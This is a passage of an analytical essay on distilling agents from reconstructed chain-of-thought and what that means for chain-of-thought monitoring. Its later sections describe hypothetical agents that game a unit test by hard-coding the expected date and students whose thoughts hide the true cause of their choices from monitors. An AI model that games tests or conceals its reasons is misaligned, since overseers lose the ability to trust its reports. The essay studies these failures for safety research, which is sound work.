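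Training on ordinary answer-visible reasoning cut the student's AIME score from 70.0 to 33.3, and the trained outline method brought it back only to 44.2. Peng and colleagues say that the training data contained nothing like competition mathematics, which could explain much of the fall. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems. To separate the effect of the training data from the effect of seeing the answer, they would have needed a student trained on answer-blind reasoning for the same kinds of question, and they report no AIME score for one. Lee and colleagues found a 27-point penalty on AIME with training data held constant, which suggests that seeing the answer may account for some of the fall, but Peng and colleagues' results don't show how much.

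On ArenaHard, with 16,000 training questions, the student scored 45.2 after training on answer-blind reasoning and 44.0 after training on ordinary answer-visible reasoning, a far smaller gap than the fall on AIME. The prompted outline method reached 48.2 and the trained one 55.1, so a student can learn more from reasoning written with the answer in view than from answer-blind reasoning. Better answers may have contributed, though, since the answer-blind reasoning was probably paired with its own answers instead of the polished ones.

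The trained annotator had learned from Qwen3-Max's reasoning, so its students may have gained their lead from a stronger model's way of solving problems as well as from the outlines. The published training formulas are also puzzling, because they put the answer in the student's input, alongside the question, when the student learns to write the outline and the reasoning. If Peng and colleagues trained it that way, the student practised with information it wouldn't have at test time, which is the mismatch they set out to reduce.

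### Repairing the student's own reasoning

An annotator may depend less on the answer if it has something else to work from. REDIST, a method from October 2026, gives it the student's own attempt and a set of documents. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, designed it for questions that require facts from several passages, mixed with irrelevant ones. (They are a different group from WebSailor's developers.)

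In REDIST, the student first drafts four attempts at each question. If one reaches the correct answer, a larger model revises it using the documents, without separately receiving the answer. If all four fail, the larger model sees the answer and must repair the faulty reasoning. Its instructions describe the answer as "a checking hint, not evidence" and forbid it to invent facts. A frozen copy of the student then reads the original draft and the edited versions. REDIST discards any that don't lead this copy to the correct answer, and keeps the remaining one that makes that answer most probable.

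This last step selects for high recoverability, the property that Peng and colleagues try to reduce. With Qwen3-8B as the student, the larger model produced usable repairs for 1,004 of the 1,625 failed drafts. For the other 621 questions, the student trained on the answer alone.

All the trained students below learned from questions in MuSiQue. The second column tests them on a different set, 2WikiMultiHopQA.

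| What the student trained on | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Correct answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| Its own successful reasoning | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| STaR's method | 51.0% | 61.3% |
| REDIST | 58.4% | 68.6% |
| REDIST without repairs | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| REDIST, rewriting without the student's draft | 55.4% | 48.3% |

On MuSiQue, REDIST's small lead over training on answers alone could be chance, given 1,000 test questions per column. Its lead on the second set is much clearer. Training on answers alone made the student do worse there than it did with no training, while training on repaired reasoning helped it with unfamiliar questions.

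In the version without repairs, the student trained on its own failed reasoning followed by the correct answer, so the 6-point difference shows that training on repaired reasoning works better than training on mistaken reasoning. Li, Shi and colleagues don't test whether repairs written with the answer would also work better than successful repairs written without it.

In the bottom row's version, the larger model saw the same documents, and the answer in the same cases, but not the student's draft. The frozen student again selected among the results by recoverability, but the score on the second set fell by 20 points, to below the untrained student's. Selecting for high recoverability was therefore not enough to produce good training material.

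Working from the draft may help because it leaves much of the student's reasoning in place. Revisions of successful drafts changed only about 1% of the tokens on average, and repairs changed about 30%. The student therefore wrote much of a repaired example before either the student or the larger model had seen the answer. Agent developers could similarly try having the student write a thought from the history, then asking an annotator to correct it only where it leads away from the logged action.

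### Applying the measures to one agent step

None of these experiments involves an agent's actions, but the same formulas work for a single step, such as the search for "High Plains (United States)".

Word overlap isn't very informative here. "High" and "Plains" are already in the history, so only "United" and "States" count. A thought that mentions the United States scores 1, and one that mentions "the American region" scores 0, though both may give the same reason.

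For steering, suppose the thought has 20 tokens and that seeing the search lowers the model's uncertainty at only two of them, "Colorado" and "American", by 1 bit each. The average drop is 0.1 bits. Measuring at five tokens could easily miss both words, so a developer should measure short thoughts at every token.

Even then, steering could miss a complete change in the model's prediction. If the model gave one word a 90% probability without the action and another word 90% with it, its uncertainty would be the same and the score would be zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would detect this change because it compares the predictions themselves. Peng and colleagues report it as an additional check. It rose by about 3% under the stronger ban, compared with 10% for steering before rescaling.

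Recoverability can be worked out from the probabilities in the original High Plains example. The search had an overall probability of 0.35, which rose to 0.8 if the teacher was thinking *Colorado*:

(log 0.8 − log 0.35) / (−log 0.35) ≈ 0.79

*Recall* scores 0.34, and *Check* scores 0 because it makes the search less likely. (The number of tokens in the action cancels out.)

*Colorado* scores 0.79 even if the teacher had the thought first and searched because of it. A good reason for an action should make that action more predictable, so a high score alone isn't evidence of rationalization. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats this predictability as a requirement for faithful reasoning. It compares two models on questions where a hint had changed their answers. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, and Qwen3-8B's reasoning also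 did more to make its answers predictable. The paper adds that a rationalization can make the answer predictable too, so only altering the reasoning can show whether the model used it.

Steering has the same limitation. If a thought leads to an action, seeing the action tells you something about the thought. With the teacher's probabilities, knowing the thought removes about a third of a bit of uncertainty about whether the agent will make this search. Knowing whether it made the search removes the same amount of uncertainty about which thought it had, so the amount doesn't show which came first.

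A fairer test compares reconstructed thoughts with thoughts that came before the same action. These are the average recoverability scores at the High Plains step, all calculated with the teacher's probabilities:

| Source of the thoughts | Average recoverability |
|---|---|
| The teacher, before making the search | 0.59 |
| The geography-minded annotator | 0.54 |
| An annotator with the teacher's priors and CoT-Factory's guidance (*w* = 2) | 0.72 |
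| An annotator that always writes *Colorado* | 0.79 |

The right baseline here is 0.59, not zero. Peng and colleagues' chat data has a baseline close to zero because a long reply can take so many forms that answer-blind reasoning hardly helps to predict the actual one. Such reasoning can help more in predicting a short action. Developers could estimate the baseline by forward sampling, at least at steps where enough thoughts lead to the logged action.

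The two annotators that favour *Colorado* too heavily stand out against that baseline. Cetin and colleagues use their penalty to guard against the same problem during training.

The geography-minded annotator scores slightly below the teacher, so it doesn't stand out. But the thought it writes most often is *Recall*, which the teacher probably didn't have. The measures can detect that an annotator relies too heavily on the action, but not that it gives the wrong reason for the action.

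## Do students learn the teacher's reasons, other workable reasons, or a habit of justifying?

Reconstructed thoughts helped some students almost as much as original ones and did others serious damage. These are the six main cases so far.

| Case | Who wrote the thoughts | What the writer saw | Filters | Original thoughts to compare with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | An unnamed model, prompted | History, action and its result | Correct answer, length, more than five tool calls | Yes, but its developers report no comparison | Good scores for 2025, but nobody knows what the new thoughts contributed |
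| OpenCUA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | History, screenshots and action (a separate check also saw the result) | No training on steps that the check rejected | No, because people made the recordings | 18.5%, against 4.4% with bare actions, though other things changed too |
| Zhu and colleagues (CoT-Factory) | A small model trained for the job | History and action | A larger model checked each problem and plan | Yes | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 26.96%, against 28.46% with originals and 18.35% untrained |
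| Zhang and colleagues (Trace Inversion) | A small model trained for the job | Question, answer and usually a summary | None | Yes for DeepSeek-R1, no for GPT-5.4 mini | JEEBench, with R1 as teacher: 36.3%, against 43.7% with originals and 28.3% untrained |
| Lee and colleagues | A copy of the student, prompted | Question and answer | Correct final answer | Yes, answer-blind reasoning from the same model | MATH-500: 78.9%, against 95.1% with answer-blind reasoning and 95.2% untrained |
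| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, prompted or trained | Question and reply | Bans or outlines to steer the writing | No | AIME 2025: 33.3% with plain explanations and 44.2% with the best outlines, against 70.0% untrained |

### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the conflict comes from how the results are reported. Zhu and colleagues report the share of the original thoughts' benefit that their reconstructions recovered, 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Lee and colleagues report how far answer-conditioned reasoning fell short of answer-blind reasoning. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, answer-conditioned reasoning gave one of the weaker models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 28% of the benefit of answer-blind reasoning, which sounds like a modest success. The formula doesn't work for Qwen3-8B, because answer-blind reasoning didn't improve its score. The model was already at 95.2%, so bad training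 data could only lower it.

A student's starting strength therefore matters a lot. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy before training correlated with the penalty at 0.76 across eight models. But after they controlled for starting accuracy, the rise in early answers still tracked the penalty closely (a partial correlation of 0.91), so the strong models' penalties weren't due only to their having more accuracy to lose. Weak students can get worse too. Three rival reconstruction methods lowered the score of Zhu and colleagues' student, which started at only 18.35%.

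The difference between actions and answers probably explains some of the rest. When Lee and colleagues' generator could see a reference program, 92.1% of its reasoning repeated a fragment of that program word for word, compared with 12.2% when it couldn't. A thought that leads up to one terminal command can reveal less of the solution. Zhu and colleagues also reject thoughts that copy long stretches of the action.

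Whether the annotator was trained or prompted doesn't fully explain the results. The two clearest successes used trained annotators, and the worst results came from prompted ones. But Lee and colleagues' prompted generator did almost no harm once they stopped asking it to justify the answer, and a trained Trace Inversion annotator failed on Zhu and colleagues' terminal tasks.

That failure also limits how much checking can explain. Zhu and colleagues' detailed check seemed to help their own student, but when they applied the same standard to Trace Inversion's thoughts, the student trained on those that passed still did worse than the untrained one on every benchmark. About 17% of steps had no acceptable thought after eight attempts, which may have contributed to the poor result.

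So none of these factors is enough by itself. I think the table suggests that reconstruction works when the student has room to improve and the new text resembles reasoning written before the outcome was known, but no experiment has varied both conditions at once.

### Three hypotheses

A student that improves after training on reconstructed thoughts could have learned any of three things:

- *Teacher's reasons*: the student picks actions on the same grounds as the teacher did.
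- *Workable reasons*: the student picks actions on grounds that the annotator supplied, which lead to good actions whether or not the teacher had them.
- *Habit*: the student picks actions in some other way, such as by matching familiar situations, and has learned to write a reason that fits.

The spreadsheet example shows how these come apart. The person clicked "Don't Update" to keep the March figures as saved (*Freeze*), but the annotator blamed unchecked data (*Caution*). After many examples like this, the student gets two new tasks:

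| New task | *Teacher's reasons* | *Workable reasons* | *Habit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report today's total from links that nobody has checked | Update | Don't Update | Don't Update |
| Report the March total from links that the IT department has approved | Don't Update | No objection to updating | Don't Update |

If the recordings include people who clicked "Update" when they needed current figures, the student could learn *Freeze* from the actions alone, even though every thought it trained on gave *Caution* as the reason.

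The hypotheses also predict different results from changing the training data. If students learn the teacher's reasons, they should improve as the reconstructions get closer to what the teacher was thinking. If they learn workable reasons, closeness to the teacher shouldn't matter, but unsound thoughts should hurt performance. If they learn a habit of justifying, the content of the thoughts should make little difference on familiar tasks, but they should struggle when they have to work something out. One student could do all three at different steps.

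### Getting closer to the teacher's text

Trace Inversion offers a rough test of whether students learn the teacher's reasons. When Zhang and colleagues trained the annotator on R1, the teacher itself, instead of R1-Weak, the annotator's text overlapped much more with R1's real reasoning. Yet the switch raised the Qwen student's scores by only 0.8 points on JEEBench and 2.6 points on MATH500.

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two texts give the same reason, so this is weak evidence. Training on R1's original reasoning also produced a much better student on JEEBench than training on either reconstruction, so the originals contained something useful that both reconstructions lacked, perhaps R1's reasons for its choices or just better physics.

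Little in these methods would lead an annotator to the teacher's own reasons. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that training on a substitute model's thoughts doesn't teach an annotator to tell the teacher's patterns of reasoning from other plausible ones. CoT-Factory's annotator also learned from a substitute, and its student still got most of the benefit. That result is easier to explain if students learn other workable reasons than if they learn the teacher's, although the substitute was closely related to the teacher.

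### What the text of a thought adds

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, April 2026) trained a web agent on the teacher's visible thoughts rather than reconstructions of them. Before training, the student succeeded on 31.0% of WebArena tasks. Training on the actions alone added 2.6 percentage points, and including the full thoughts added another 7.9.

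Training on thoughts cut off at 500 characters left the student's performance unchanged. The truncated text cancelled out what the student would have learned from the actions, so the thoughts must have affected its training. But this doesn't show that the student needed the reasons in those thoughts, because learning to stop mid-sentence may disrupt the next action whatever the sentence was about.

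Zhu and colleagues left the teacher's original thoughts in the record for the student to read, but trained the student to predict only the actions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the student scored 19.48%, barely above the 18.35% it scored without training, and on Terminal-Bench 1.0 its score dropped from 28.75% to 10.00%. Averaged over all their measures, this method gave about 13% of the benefit of full training.

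If thoughts were decoration, practising the actions should have been nearly enough. Apparently the student needed practice at writing the thoughts too. (There's another possible explanation. The student practised choosing actions after the teacher's thoughts, then had to choose them after its own, which were probably worse.)

In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on reconstructed reasoning seems to have hurt a Llama student on easy programming problems but helped it on harder ones. The student scored 20.7% on HumanEval+, a test of short programming problems. When they removed the reasoning from the programming examples and kept the answers, it scored 51.2%. On the longer problems of LiveCodeBench, the same change cut its score from 10.0% to 5.3%.

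### WebCoT: rewriting thoughts to show reflection and retreat

In *WEBCOT*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B to use websites by rewriting thoughts in its own successful trajectories. They wanted it to learn three skills, and they gave the writer of the new thoughts different information for each.

For reflection, they found trajectories in which the agent had looped back to a page it had already seen. They cut out the loop and had GPT-4o-mini write new thoughts for the remaining steps, showing it the current action and everything that happened afterwards.

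For branching, the agent proposed several actions, GPT-4o predicted and scored the likely result of each, and the agent took the highest-scoring one. The rewritten thought lists the options, predictions and scores. It is a rare case where the rewrite is largely faithful to the teacher's reasoning, because it describes the procedure that picked the action.

For rollback, they inserted a different action into a successful trajectory. If that action led to failure, they told a model that it wouldn't work and had the model write a reason for going back.

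The resulting student scored 41.0% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. A student trained on successful trajectories from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, with QwQ's own thoughts, scored 30.7%. The rewritten thoughts may not explain all of this 10.3-point lead over direct imitation, because the two students also learned from different actions. Adding the rollback examples, which contain a move that is rare in other trajectories, raised the first student's score by 6.7 points.

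Hu and colleagues also compared rewritten and original thoughts on the same trajectories, which is a better test of the rewriting itself.

| Training data | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, rewritten thoughts | 31.8% | 17.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, original thoughts | 31.4% | 11.3% | 47.0% |
| Reflection and branching, rewritten thoughts | 34.4% | 15.1% | 52.0% |
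| The same, original thoughts | 28.0% | 20.8% | 48.0% |
| Reflection, with every trajectory rewritten | 19.2% | 9.4% | 49.0% |

Rewriting usually helped, but not on Mind2Web-Live when branching was included. The percentages for that benchmark are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, so each difference there is only three tasks. The clearest benefit was on WebVoyager with branching, where the rewritten thoughts described how the agent had actually chosen.

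In the first row, Hu and colleagues rewrote thoughts with the future in view only in the trajectories with circles, and kept the original thoughts in the others. In the last row, they rewrote the thoughts in all the trajectories, and the WebVoyager score fell by more than 12 points, to below the 24.7% that Llama scored without training.

They take this as a reason to save elaborate reasoning for tasks that need it. Hindsight is an equally good explanation, and the student's mistakes support it. The student was trained on thoughts whose writer knew what would happen next, and it wrote as though it had the same knowledge. On an Apple page that gave no price for the iPhone 16 Pro, it wrote that the page listed a starting price of $799 (the real price was $999). On a page with five numbered elements, it decided to click number 11.

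The student's wording also shows the annotator's influence. GPT-4o-mini was asked how necessary the current action was. In the iPhone example, the student calls "the current action" of stopping and answering "both necessary and sufficient", although it is supposed to be still deciding what to do. This is a clear example of *Habit*. Hu and colleagues could have separated hindsight from overthinking by rewriting every trajectory again with the later steps hidden, but they don't report doing so.

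### Scrambled, irrelevant and late reasons

If a student can learn from thoughts that make no sense, it can't be learning the reasons in them. Several researchers have tested whether students can do this by deliberately damaging the thoughts, although none of the following experiments involved agents using tools.

Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of a search algorithm's steps. When the researchers swapped these records between mazes, so that none matched its problem, the models did about as well as before, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The records therefore helped for some reason other than their meaning. But search steps are very different from thoughts in English, and these models had never learned English, so they had no prior understanding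 of the text to draw on.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on long mathematical reasoning. The model scored only 3.2 points lower when trained on reasoning that ended in wrong answers than when trained on correct reasoning. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered its score much more. The student seems to have learned how to approach a problem, which a well-organised attempt still shows even if it contains a wrong calculation.

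In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained small students to answer multiple-choice questions first and give the teacher's rationale second. These students did better than students that gave the rationale first. At test time they could stop after the answer, so the rationale had helped them in training even though they didn't write out any reasoning before answering. Scrambling the rationale's words didn't remove the benefit, and a few key words were enough to produce it. Perhaps "refrigerator" in the rationale for an answer about milk helps a student connect the two, whatever the word order.

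These students answered before explaining, which looks like strong support for *Habit*, but it may hold only where the student can recognise the answer. Lee and colleagues also found no clear penalty on multiple-choice questions, but a large one when the student had to derive something. Agents do both kinds of work. They need recognition to click "Save" after editing a file, and several steps of reasoning to find out why a program crashes. An experiment could test this by training one agent with thoughts before its actions and another with the same thoughts after them, but none of the six cases in the table does so.

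The mathematics results also support the idea that order matters more than content. In Lee and colleagues' worst examples, deleting the one line that stated the answer too early undid most of the harm. Their answer-conditioned student committed to an answer early in 74.2% of its wrong solutions, against 44.7% of its correct ones. Hard problems may lead any student to guess early, but this is what *Habit* would look like when it fails, with the student naming an answer, arguing for it and not correcting it.

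Test scores can hide such problems. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examines each reasoning step of students trained on medical reasoning and finds that their accuracy rose while their reasoning got worse. In a follow-up check on school mathematics, training Qwen3-8B on a teacher's reasoning changed its accuracy by no more than about a point, even though a judge model had flagged errors more often in the teacher's reasoning than in the untrained student's (8.8% against 6.7%).

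I expect the content of the thoughts to matter more for agents than it does in mazes, because an agent that misreads a file size in its thought may then delete the wrong file. Zhu and colleagues' gain from checking facts fits this, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The experiments fit *Workable reasons* best when the thoughts are sound and the task takes real work, and *Habit* best when the writer argued backwards or the student can recognise what to do. They provide very little support for *Teacher's reasons*, mostly because hardly anyone has tested it.

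### When the teacher knows something the record leaves out

*Workable reasons* has a gap in it. A reason can work for the teacher and fail for the student because the teacher knew more.

Suppose a question asks who first published a certain novelist, who trained as a dentist and grew up in a harbour town. Ten novelists fit these clues. The teacher recalls the right one from its training and immediately searches for that novelist's name and "first publisher", only for confirmation. The annotator sees the clues and the search, and writes, "The dental training and the harbour town point to this novelist, so I'll look up the publisher."

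The clues point to ten people rather than one. The student, which remembers none of them, learns to name someone confidently after reading some clues and then look for confirmation. Because developers keep only successful trajectories, the name was right every time in the training data. When the student does the same with a new question, it will be right about one time in ten.

Suppose the student can find the novelist 70% of the time by searching for the clues, but only 10% of the time by guessing. If the teacher answered from memory on half of the training questions, and the student can't tell which half a new question resembles, it will guess half the time. Its success rate is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%, assuming it doesn't recover from a wrong guess. It would have done better without the examples that the teacher answered from memory.

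Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's behaviour, know this problem well. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a row of doors. One door opens with a code and always gives 1 point. Among four other doors, one gives 2 points and the rest take away 2. The expert can see which door gives 2 points and always opens it. An imitator that can't see this learns to pick one of the four at random, and loses 1 point on average. It never learns to enter the code, its best option, because the expert never needs to.

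Like the expert's view of the doors, a large model's memory and any thinking its provider hides can shape its actions without being visible to the student. This may be why Lù and Reddy's student ended up worse than an untrained one when its teacher had a larger thinking budget, even though that teacher produced nearly as many training examples (15,351 against 16,353). The student may have been copying actions without seeing the reasons for them, though the teacher's actions may also have been different.

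Describing the teacher's reasoning accurately wouldn't solve the problem. If the annotator somehow knew about the memory and wrote "I remember that it was this novelist", the student would learn to claim memories it doesn't have. The example itself needs to change, including the action.

Some existing safeguards help a little. REDIST prompts the larger model to repair a student's reasoning using "only the evidence, not outside knowledge" and to remove unsupported claims (Li, Shi and colleagues). This suits questions that come with all the necessary documents, but an agent starts with none and has to base its first search on something other than documents.

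CoT-Factory checks whether the history supports the reasoning, so it should reject the claim that the clues point to one person. But the checker is also a large model, and if its training also covered the novelist, it may accept the claim as common knowledge. Reinforcement-Learned Teachers comes closer to solving this problem because it penalises text to which the student assigns low probability, so the penalty depends on what the student has learned. It would penalise the surprising name in the thought, but the action would still contain that name.

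A more direct method would be to ask the teacher each question several times with its tools switched off. If it often answers correctly, its searches may only confirm what it already knew, and the developer can drop the question or keep it for students that also know the answer. WebSailor's rare entities and blurred details probably prevented many such cases, since the teacher was less likely to have memorised the answers.

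None of the six cases shows how common such cases are. The closest evidence involves other kinds of hidden information. In WebCoT, the annotator knew the later pages, and the student began inventing facts. In LEAP, the teacher knew where the objects were, and the student failed nearly every game when the teacher used that knowledge openly.

### Whether reinforcement learning repairs it

These concerns may not matter much if reinforcement learning follows, because the student then attempts tasks with its own knowledge and gets no reward for a bad guess. WebSailor and SynPlanResearch-R1 both used such a stage. In SynPlanResearch-R1, students ended up about equally good whether they had started from original or rewritten thoughts.

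The repair depends on the student still sometimes trying something better. Suppose that after fine-tuning it names a novelist in 95% of attempts and searches for the clues in 5%. A group of eight attempts, as in WebSailor's training, has a 34% chance of including at least one search for the clues. The other 66% of groups contain only guesses. If each guess is right 10% of the time, 57% of those groups include at least one lucky guess, which training then makes more likely. Over many questions, training should still favor searching, because it succeeds far more often. But if fine-tuning has reduced searching to one attempt in 200, only 4% of groups will include it, and progress could be very slow.

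Reinforcement learning may also correct the student's actions without correcting what it writes. For example, the student might write that the clues point to a particular novelist, get search results showing that they don't, and then answer correctly. The reward for the correct answer raises the probability of everything the student wrote in that attempt, including the false claim.

Many students never go through reinforcement learning. Lù and Reddy use only supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues don't include reinforcement learning even as a comparison, because training on live websites is slow and the sites keep changing.

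Another option is to have a better-informed model score the student's own attempts sentence by sentence, so the student learns from situations it actually encounters. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) finds that when the scoring model was given a reference solution, its signal changed about as much at the student's correct sentences as at its mistakes. When the model was given a critique of the attempt instead, the signal rose only at the mistakes. For the novelist question, a critique could mention that nine other people fit the clues, while the reference solution would give only the name.

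## What reconstructed training data means for reading an agent's thoughts

Developers often use a second AI model, called a monitor, that reads an agent's actions, thoughts or both and can stop the agent before it does harm. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this as typical practice. Thoughts are useful to a monitor because an agent may write down a harmful plan before carrying it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading them alongside other safety methods, but warns that the approach may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their choices affect it. Training an agent on reconstructed thoughts is one of those choices.

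### How researchers test whether a thought is faithful

An alteration test changes an agent's thought and checks whether its action changes too. For example, an agent that has to report a sales total from a spreadsheet might think about keeping the saved figures, then click "Don't Update" when asked about updating the links. A researcher could replace that thought with one about needing current figures and let the agent choose again. If it still clicks "Don't Update", the thought probably didn't determine the click. The replacement has to fit the task and the earlier steps, because a sensible agent should ignore a thought that contradicts its task. Researchers can also delete the thought or put a mistake in it.

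In an early-answer test, the researcher stops the model after each step of its reasoning and makes it answer immediately. If it gives the same answer before the first step as at the end, the steps in between probably didn't produce that answer. Ye and colleagues illustrate this test with the model Llama-3-8B by cutting short its reasoning on a school mathematics problem, then illustrate a second test by inserting a logical error into the reasoning.

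In a hint test, the researcher plants a known cause for an agent's choice and checks whether the agent's thoughts mention it. Suppose an agent chooses between two software libraries in 200 tasks and does each task twice, once normally and once with a comment in a file saying that the boss prefers library B. In 80 tasks it picks B only when the comment is there, and in 20 of those its thought mentions the comment, so the disclosure rate is 25%. Agents also vary from run to run, so the researcher should repeat the tasks without the comment. If 10 tasks switch to B in the repeat run, the comment probably caused only about 70 of the 80 switches, and the disclosure rate is closer to 29%.

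These tests go back to 2023. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al.) planted biases in prompts and found that models followed them without mentioning them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al.) cut models' reasoning short and added mistakes to it. Anthropic's 2025 experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, described earlier, was a hint test.

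In newer tests, a monitor reads the model's thoughts without its final answer and has to predict something about its behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) proposed a large set of these tests, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six of them to 12 models. Some plant an influence, such as an answer hint in a science question, an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, or a stored memory about the user that could sway a recommendation. In others, the monitor has to say which theorems the model used, or whether it will claim to have finished a task when it lacked the information to do so.

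Alteration tests check whether changing an agent's thought can change its action, and hint tests check whether the thought mentions what influenced the agent, so an agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

### A thought can control the action and leave out its cause

The worry about reconstructed thoughts rests on four premises:

1. The student writes its thought before it acts, and in its training examples the thought led up to the action. The thought can therefore come to control the action.
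2. The annotator wrote each thought to fit an action it had already seen, so the thoughts tend to predict the actions well.
3. The annotator could name only causes that it could see or guess. It left out others, like the coin flips in SynPlanResearch-R1.
4. Some of the missing causes left traces that the student can detect in its own tasks.

If all four hold, the student can learn to respond to such a trace by writing a suitable thought and then acting on it. Changing the thought would change the action, but the thought wouldn't mention the trace that prompted it.

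Suppose a company records its staff ordering office supplies. They nearly always choose a supplier called Brant over its rival, Amsel, because Brant pays them a commission, which never appears on the screen. The annotator writes that price matters most for the order when Brant is cheaper, and that delivery time matters most when Brant is faster. Each thought describes the offers accurately and gives a sensible reason.

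Taken together, though, the thoughts don't consistently favour price over speed or speed over price. The best predictor of which one is given more weight in a thought is which one favours Brant. Training rewards good prediction, so the student is likely to learn to find Brant's advantage, write that it matters most, and order from Brant.

Suppose a researcher then tests the student on 100 new orders in which one supplier is cheaper and the other faster:

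| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the thought with one that favours the other supplier | The student switches supplier in 95 orders |
| Have a monitor predict the order from the thought | The monitor is right about 98 orders |
| Search the thoughts for a stated preference for Brant | No mentions |
| Swap the suppliers' names and keep the offers the same | The student still orders from Brant 95 times, with the opposite priority |

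The first two results would look like good evidence of faithfulness. Only swapping the names exposes the real cause, and the researcher has to suspect the name before trying the swap. A monitor that read one thought at a time would miss the problem, though one that compared many thoughts might detect that the student's priorities kept changing in Brant's favour.

Reconstruction could even improve a student's results on alteration tests. CoT-Factory's guidance favours thoughts that point clearly to the recorded action, so a student trained on them may follow its own thoughts more closely than one trained on a teacher's looser original thoughts. A monitor could then predict the student's next action more easily, but would learn no more about why the student had the thought behind it.

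The experiments with students trained on reconstructed thoughts test only parts of this argument. Switching off the thoughts of OpenCUA's student and UI-TARS-7B showed how much those students needed them, but not whether the thoughts revealed what caused the students' actions. Zhu and colleagues trained some students on original thoughts and others on reconstructed thoughts for the same actions. Those students would have been ideal for a hint test, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

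### Original thoughts leave out causes too

A student that copies its teacher's original thoughts also copies their omissions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to acknowledge about three-quarters of the hints it used, so any argument that treats the original thoughts as a complete record is wrong. Replacing them with reconstructed ones might not lose much.

Original and reconstructed reasoning may not be equally good training data, even if the teacher only sometimes admits what influenced it, because partial disclosure still gives a student something to learn from. Suppose a teacher follows a hint in 1,000 training steps and admits it in 250. If the annotator that reconstructs the reasoning mentions the hint in only 20 of the 1,000, the student gets far less practice at admitting an influence. But the annotator might mention the hint more often than the teacher did, since its input includes both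 the hint and the matching action. If it does so in 600 steps, reconstruction has improved the data. Developers who have both versions could count these mentions without training any students.

Another objection is that the missing cause may not carry over to the student. SynPlanResearch-R1's student, for example, never sees a random plan. The argument applies only when the cause does carry over, as Brant's name does. Such causes are probably common in recordings of people, who have habits and loyalties they don't type into the computer, but this is a guess.

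A monitor may also not need to know what motivates an agent's action. If a thought reliably predicts that the agent is about to delete a customer's files, the monitor can stop the agent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards thoughts for being informative about the model's own output. The method improved monitoring in all three tested models whose thoughts had become less useful to monitors, for example because training had compressed the thoughts or taught the model to evade a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose thoughts had not been degraded.

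This is good evidence that predictive thoughts are worth having. But the thoughts about Brant would also score well on that measure, since a reader could predict from each one which supplier the student will choose. Prediction is enough when the action is harmful in itself, but not when each action looks acceptable and only the pattern behind them is a problem.

Reconstructed thoughts may also be easier to check, because a monitor, or a person reviewing its alerts, can read a 100-token thought more easily than 1,500 tokens of false starts. WebSailor's progress-report style would help with this, but the false starts it leaves out might have contained the only sign of trouble.

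### A teacher that games a test and admits it

The loss is easiest to see when the original thought contains a confession. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that turns a date into a day number. One test still fails, and it checks only 29 February 2028, which is day 60 of the year. The agent edits the function to return 60 for that exact date, and the test passes. It could have had either of these thoughts:

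- *Game*: the bug is hard to find, but the test checks only this date, so return the answer it expects.
- *Leap*: leap days need special handling, so add a case for this one.

Suppose the teacher games tests fairly often, while the annotator rarely does:

| Thought | Chance it leads to the edit | Teacher's prior | After seeing the edit | Annotator's prior | After seeing the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
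| *Game* | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| *Leap* | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The annotator usually writes *Leap*, even though the teacher's actual reasoning was usually *Game*. A better-behaved annotator will tend to give more innocent explanations of another model's cheating. The same model might identify the cheat immediately if a developer asked it to review the edit, but here it has to write a reason in the agent's voice, and some pipelines explicitly prompt it for a logical justification.

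Suppose the training data contains 300 edits like this. They all passed the test, so a filter for success keeps them all. The developer also uses a model to read the thoughts and remove any trajectory in which the agent plans to game a test. If this second filter catches every *Game* thought, it removes about 245 of the 300 edits when it reads the original thoughts, but only about 81 when it reads the reconstructed ones. Of the 219 edits that remain after it reads the reconstructed thoughts, the teacher made about 180 to game the test.

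The student then learns the edit together with a clean explanation. If it later makes a similar edit, a monitor reading its thoughts will see an agent handling leap days carefully. *Leap* might even pass a check as detailed as CoT-Factory's, because the failing test does involve a leap day.

Training on the confessions could be worse, however. A student that learns *Game* practises deciding to cheat and might do so in other kinds of task, whereas *Leap* may teach it only a clumsy way to fix dates. The safest order is to run the filter on the original thoughts, discard the whole trajectory when it finds a confession, and then rewrite the thoughts in the remaining trajectories. Developers can't do this when the provider hides the original thoughts.

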